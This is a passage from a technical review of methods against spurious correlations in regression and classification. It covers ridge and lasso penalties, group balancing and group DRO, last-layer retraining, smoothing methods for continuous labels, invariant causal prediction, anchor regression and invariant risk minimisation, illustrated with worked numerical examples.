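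Ridge can increase the size of a spurious weight, although Hong and colleagues also state that it cannot. Their proof shows that ridge shrinks the weights along each eigenvector, but that does not imply smaller weights on individual inputs. In the running example, ridge moves weight onto s because it shrinks the weights along the eigenvectors unequally. Hong and colleagues found in their own experiments that ridge could increase the reliance.

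They consider one known and one unknown core input, both with positive weights, and a spurious input that is an exact, positively weighted combination of the two. They derive that the combination's coefficients must add up to at most 1 for the lasso to remove the spurious input. This is essentially the irrepresentable condition. They claim that standardising the inputs guarantees it. But if the core inputs are independent, standardising makes the *squares* of the coefficients add up to 1, so the coefficients can add up to as much as 1.41.

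The tests on real data gave mixed results. On coloured digits, whose colours matched the label in training and were reversed in testing, a suitable penalty removed most of the harm. On MultiNLI, penalties above 0.01 reduced the weights on the spurious features but also made the predictions worse. On both datasets, every penalty except causal effect regularisation pushed the weights on the unknown core features towards zero, and the weights on the spurious features still varied. A regression predicting how long patients stayed in intensive care also kept relying on spurious inputs, which the experimenters generated from the label.

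The penalties were less effective in a small neural network. With the penalty on its first layer, the network still relied on the spurious input even when that input depended only on known core inputs, which was the easiest case for the linear model.

*Adaptive-CaRe* (2026) reports a similar problem with standard penalties on synthetic data. Models trained with weight decay (a ridge penalty) and early stopping gave spurious inputs more importance than the causes of the label. A penalty designed to favour causal inputs reversed this order in a neural network, and strengthening the penalty further reduced reliance on the spurious inputs.

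## What do group labels or data from several sources add?

Labels for the spurious attribute let us rebalance the training data so that the attribute no longer predicts the target. Data from several sources, such as different hospitals or cameras, let us search for weights that fit equally well in all of them. Attribute labels help less when some of them are wrong, and extra sources help less when they resemble each other.

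### Balancing the data

If x and s are independent in the training data, ridge regression gives s an average weight of zero at every penalty. In the running example, a model trained on about 1,220 such samples predicts as well on independent draws as one trained on 2,000 correlated samples, when each uses its best penalty (both have an excess loss of 0.245).

But attribute labels don't usually provide such data. They let us balance s against the label y by reweighting or subsampling groups, but if y is noisy, this does not make s independent of x. Suppose a single pair of x and s has a correlation of 0.8, the true weight on x is 1, and the noise variance is 0.25. With unlimited data, least squares gives x a weight of 1 and s a weight of 0. If we reweight the data so that s and y become independent but keep their variances, the weights become 1.27 and −0.41. In the reweighted data, x is still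 correlated with s but y is not, so the model subtracts the part of x that s predicts.

These weights are best for test data in which s and y are independent. On data where x and s are independent, their excess loss is 0.24. The two kinds of balance lead to the same weights only if the labels have no noise.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the highest average loss of any group, instead of the average over all examples. In the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO fails on its own in large networks because, as with reweighting, a network that fits every training example has almost no loss left in any group. With a stronger ridge penalty or early stopping, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy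 stayed high.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) proves that, under standard regularity conditions, a solution to a group DRO problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the group losses. Group DRO therefore sets the group weights automatically, but it still uses a feature that lowers the loss in every group.

The method also assumes that the groups can reach similar losses. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that if one group has much noisier labels, the model either overfits that noise or ends up with unequal losses. Subtracting a baseline for each group's noise can keep the noisy group from dominating.

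### Refitting the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposed Deep Feature Reweighting, which takes less compute. The method refits only the trained network's last layer, which is a linear model, on a small group-balanced dataset. It assumes that ordinary training has already learned the core feature well enough. The parity experiments fit this assumption, since most neurons there specialised in one feature or the other. In the XOR model, a refit at the end of the analysed training would probably have little core signal to use.

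In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data. They found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

The balanced dataset also has to be large enough for the number of features. In the running example, 400 examples with x and s independent give an excess loss of 0.64 at best, much worse than the 0.245 from 2,000 correlated examples.

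### When attribute labels are wrong

A few wrong attribute labels can do a lot of damage because the groups that matter most are small. Suppose the attribute agrees with a two-class label in 95% of examples, and 5% of the attribute labels are wrong at random. Half of the apparent minority examples actually belong to the majority. After balancing the apparent groups, the true attribute agrees with the label in 75% of examples, not the intended 50%. With 1% of attribute labels wrong, it agrees in 58%.

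Wrong group labels also cause group DRO to underestimate a model's error on the minority. If half the examples labeled as minority actually belong to the majority, a model that gets every majority example right and every true minority example wrong would have an error of only 50% on the labeled minority.

### Groups for a continuous label

Xu and colleagues study what they call *deep spurious regression*, in which a network predicts a continuous label that correlates with an attribute in the training data. They test the network on data balanced across the full label range and all attribute values. As with worst-group error, the groups depend on how the labels are binned. Narrow bins leave many groups with few or no examples, while wide bins combine easy and hard cases.

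If the core feature contains measurement error, the linear theory predicts the pattern in their rotated-digit experiment, where errors grew smoothly away from a colour's common range of angles. For one pair with a true core weight of 1, the least squares weights a and b satisfy b = r(1 − a). The average error for a given x and s is therefore

x − ax − bs = (1 − a)(x − rs)

Here rs is the typical core value for that background. With a correlation of 0.8 and measurement noise of 0.25, the error is 0.41 times the distance from rs. A rare combination close to the common range can therefore be easy to predict, and counting examples would not show this.

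Xu and colleagues also varied how similar the label distributions of three colours were. The network's features overlapped for colours with similar distributions and formed separate clusters for colours with different ones. The researchers therefore shared information between similar attribute values as well as between neighbouring labels.

### Two ways of smoothing

Both of their methods give more weight to examples from sparse parts of the data. For each attribute value, they first smooth the distribution of labels over neighbouring bins and weight each example by an inverse power of the smoothed density. They then smooth across attribute values. If n(k, a) is the number of examples in bin k with attribute value a, they replace it with

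Σ K(a, a′) n(k, a′)

where the sum runs over all attribute values a′, and K(a, a′) is larger for more similar values. An inverse power of this smoothed count gives a second weight. The network trains on the absolute error multiplied by both weights.

The methods differ in how they measure similarity. L-MDS compares label distributions by how far labels would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. F-MDS compares the average features inside the network and updates them during training. Multidimensional scaling then places the attribute values as points on a plane, and K decreases as the distance between points increases.

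Suppose two colours have 3 and 200 images in the same bin. If the width of K equals the distance between the two colours, each colour's smoothed count is 0.62 times its own count plus 0.38 times the other's, so the counts become about 77 and 126. If the weight is the inverse square root of the count, an image of the rarer colour then counts 1.3 times as much as one of the other colour, instead of 8.2 times. So this step mostly limits the extra weight on rare combinations when another attribute value covers the same labels. The method sets the width to the median distance between attribute values, so with only two values the shares stay the same however different the values are.

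### Results on faces, skies, poverty and code

The table shows the average absolute error on test data. The other baselines include label smoothing without shared information between attributes, and Rank-N-Contrast, which trains a network's features to preserve the order of the labels.

| Dataset: label (attribute) | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Best other baseline | L-MDS | F-MDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
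| UTKFace: age (ethnicity) | 7.39 | 7.43 | 7.23, label smoothing | 7.30 | 7.22 |
| SkyFinder: temperature (camera) | 3.68 | 3.62 | 3.49, Rank-N-Contrast | 3.54 | 3.56 |
| PovertyMap: poverty index (country) | 0.504 | 0.492 | 0.494, Rank-N-Contrast | 0.486 | 0.488 |
| CodeNet: run time in ms (programming language) | 268.7 | not tested | 248.2, square-root reweighting | 243.4 | 250.5 |

The first three tasks used an 18-layer image network, and CodeNet used a pretrained language model. The better of the two methods had 2 to 9% less error than ordinary training. The gains were larger where data were sparse. On CodeNet, F-MDS lowered the error from 530 to 429 milliseconds in groups with fewer than 20 training examples. The error sometimes rose in well-represented groups, as on UTKFace, where it went from 4.34 to about 4.65 years in groups with over 100 examples.

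In another test, some age ranges were removed from the training data. F-MDS reduced the error from 13.5 to 12.0 years in the gaps and from 25.7 to 20.9 years beyond the remaining range. The error barely changed at ages that still had data.

The advantage over other baselines is less convincing. On UTKFace, F-MDS beats label smoothing by 0.01 years, but results varied by about 0.1 years between random seeds. L-MDS and F-MDS have the best average ranks across datasets and metrics, at 3.55 and 3.68, followed by Rank-N-Contrast at 4.70, but this ranking leaves out square-root reweighting, a much simpler method whose ranks on the four datasets average 4.63. Combining L-MDS and F-MDS did not reliably help, and on UTKFace it was slightly worse than ordinary training.

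Some of these attributes are also not strictly spurious. A camera's location carries information about temperature that a picture of the sky may lack, and the programming language affects how fast code runs. The experiments measure errors, not reliance on the attribute, so lower errors don't establish that the networks used it less. Both methods need attribute labels during training, and Xu and colleagues did not test them with wrong labels.

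### When several sources are useful

If s adds nothing once x is known, least squares on enough pooled data already gives it almost no weight. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature *exogenously* spurious if it is uncorrelated with the label noise. Including such a feature only makes the estimates a little noisier. An *endogenously* spurious feature is correlated with the label noise, so it biases the weights however much data there is. Data from several sources helps most with endogenously spurious features, such as the colour that followed wrong labels in the coloured-digit experiments.

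In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the core input has variance q, the label equals the core input plus noise of variance q, and a second input, s, equals the label plus noise of variance 1. The value of q is 10 in one source and 20 in the other. Least squares on both inputs gives s a weight of 0.91 in the first source and 0.95 in the second. Least squares on the core input alone gives that input a weight of 1 in both sources.

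### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, search for stable regressions by testing every subset of the inputs. A subset passes if the data are consistent with the same weights and error distribution in every source. The method selects the inputs that appear in every passing subset. If each test has a 5% error rate, the probability that all selected inputs belong to the true set is at least 95%.

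The main version assumes a linear model with no hidden causes shared by the inputs and the label. The sources may differ in any way that leaves unchanged both the label's dependence on its causes and the noise in the label. Arjovsky's example violates this assumption because the noise variance differs between sources, so even the core input alone fails the test. Several later works use a weaker condition. *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (2026), for example, requires only that the average label, given the core inputs, follows the same linear formula in every source.

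Invariant causal prediction selects no inputs if the sources are too similar or if only their backgrounds differ. When only the backgrounds differ, the labels have the same distribution in every source, so the regression with no inputs passes the test. The method selects only inputs that appear in every passing subset, so it selects none. The core feature has to vary between sources too.

Peters and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds when the data are grouped into sources incorrectly. But mixing up the sources makes them more alike, so the method will tend to select fewer inputs. Computation is another obstacle because the 800 inputs in the running example have 2⁸⁰⁰ subsets.

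### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, avoid the search over subsets by penalising errors that differ between sources. Let R be the prediction error y − f(x, s), and R̄ its average within the example's source. Anchor regression minimises the average of

(R − R̄)² + γR̄²

Setting γ = 1 gives least squares. A larger γ penalises models that predict too high on average in one source and too low in another.

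In an example with two equally large sources, the core input has variance 1 and the label is the core input plus noise of variance 0.25. The spurious feature s is the label plus separate noise of variance 0.25, shifted up by 0.5 in one source and down by 0.5 in the other. A weight of b on s makes the average error −b/2 in one source and b/2 in the other, so the second term becomes γb²/4. This is a ridge penalty on the spurious weight alone. The solution is b = 1/(2 + γ), and the weight on the core input is 1 − b.

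| γ | Weight on x | Weight on s | C | Squared error, training sources | Squared error, s shifted by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the objective equals the largest average squared error over shifts up to a size set by γ, in the same directions as the shifts between the sources. Here the limit is √γ times the training shift of 0.5, so γ = 16 is the best choice for shifts of up to 2. Ordinary ridge regression has a similar guarantee against independent measurement noise added to every input.

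The theory behind anchor regression assumes that the variables have the same linear relationships in every source, and that sources differ only in the variables' averages. If two versions of the running example had correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 but the same averages, anchor regression would give the least squares weights at every γ. Assigning a tenth of the examples to the wrong source weakens the method only slightly. At γ = 16, the weight on s would be 0.08 instead of 0.06, and a larger γ would compensate.

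Complete invariance isn't always desirable. In one example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the shift affects a hidden cause of both the input and the label, and the true causal weight predicts worse than least squares for shifts of every size.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Photographs have no separate input for "boat" or "water", so selecting pixels is of little use. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead learns a representation of the inputs for which the same final weights are best in every source. Its practical version penalises a model if multiplying all its predictions by a common factor would reduce the loss in any source. The penalty is the squared gradient of each source's loss with respect to that factor.

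For a linear model with weights θ, the penalty is zero when every source satisfies

θᵀ(Σₑθ − uₑ) = 0

where Σₑ is the covariance of the inputs in source e, and uₑ holds their covariances with the label. In Arjovsky's example, the equations for the two sources together force the weight on s to zero. But each source adds only one equation, so a few sources cannot determine hundreds of weights.

Suppose there are two sources and two spurious features with equal noise. In one source, the features follow the label with strengths 0.9 and 0.5, and in the other with strengths 0.5 and 0.9. Each feature's strength changes between sources, but their average follows the label with a strength of 0.7 in both. A representation made of the core feature and this average therefore passes the invariance test and predicts better than the core feature alone. It would fail the test if a third source had strengths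 of 0.2 and 0.3, because the average's strength there would be 0.25.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves the general result for linear classification with normally distributed features and unlimited data. Under mild conditions, the best IRM solution ignores the spurious features, those that vary between sources, only if there are more sources than spurious features, so 400 spurious features would require at least 401 sources. With fewer sources, a model that uses only the spurious features can perform better than the correct one on the training sources. Nonlinear representations can fail even more badly, because a model can look almost perfectly invariant in training and still rely on the spurious features in a new source.

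*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the linear version of IRM can miss natural invariances and generalise worse than ordinary training, even when the distributions are known exactly. Sampling error makes these failures worse. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) tested IRM on problems with five core and five spurious dimensions and between two and ten sources. IRM came close to the ideal model on one type of problem, but ordinary training beat it on another. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) proves that, under extra assumptions, its own method needs far fewer sources than IRM, for which the required number still grows linearly.

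### How many sources are enough?

If the core features are among the measured inputs, data from two sources can be enough to estimate the regression weights. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier method that does this about as accurately as ordinary regression does when there are no endogenously spurious features. The method requires that, for every subset of inputs containing an endogenously spurious feature, the best weights differ between at least two sources.

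Sources can differ a lot and still violate this condition. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the label has variance 1, and s is the label multiplied by 0.5 in one source and by 2 in the other, plus noise of variance 1. Least squares on s alone gives it a weight of 0.4 in both sources, so by this criterion s looks as stable as the core feature. The remaining error variance is 0.8 in the first source and 0.2 in the second, so invariant causal prediction would detect the difference with enough data. In a synthetic test in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two sources left several plausible sets of inputs, and adding a third left only one.

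### The cost of searching

Even when the data determine the answer, it can be very hard to compute. Gu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any nonempty set of inputs has the same nonzero weights in two sources is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time in the number of inputs.

The proof translates 3SAT, a standard logic problem, into a regression problem. A formula with k clauses becomes a problem with 7k + 1 inputs, and each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one stable set. The problem remains hard even if the covariances are known exactly, the inputs are uncorrelated in one source, and there is at most one stable set. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time approximation method can guarantee a relative error below d^(−ε) in every case, for any fixed ε > 0, where d is now the total number of inputs. These are worst-case results, so real datasets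 may be much easier.

Gu and colleagues therefore propose a method that is fast under extra assumptions. It adds a penalty to the pooled squared error:

γ Σ wⱼ|θⱼ|

The factor wⱼ measures how much the predictions from input j vary between sources. In the simplest version, it comes from regressions on that input alone. If the core inputs are uncorrelated with each other in every source and the sources differ enough to identify them, a large enough γ recovers the true weights. More general versions also examine larger subsets of inputs, which takes more computation but needs weaker assumptions. If the sources barely differ, every wⱼ is close to zero and the method reduces to least squares on the pooled data.

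As in anchor regression, an intermediate γ keeps some of the predictive value of unstable features. Gu and colleagues give the example of telling cows from camels when the background matches the animal in 95% of photographs from one source and 70% from another. A fully invariant model ignores the background, which protects it if the match disappears or reverses but can make it less accurate in any new source where the background matches more than half the time.
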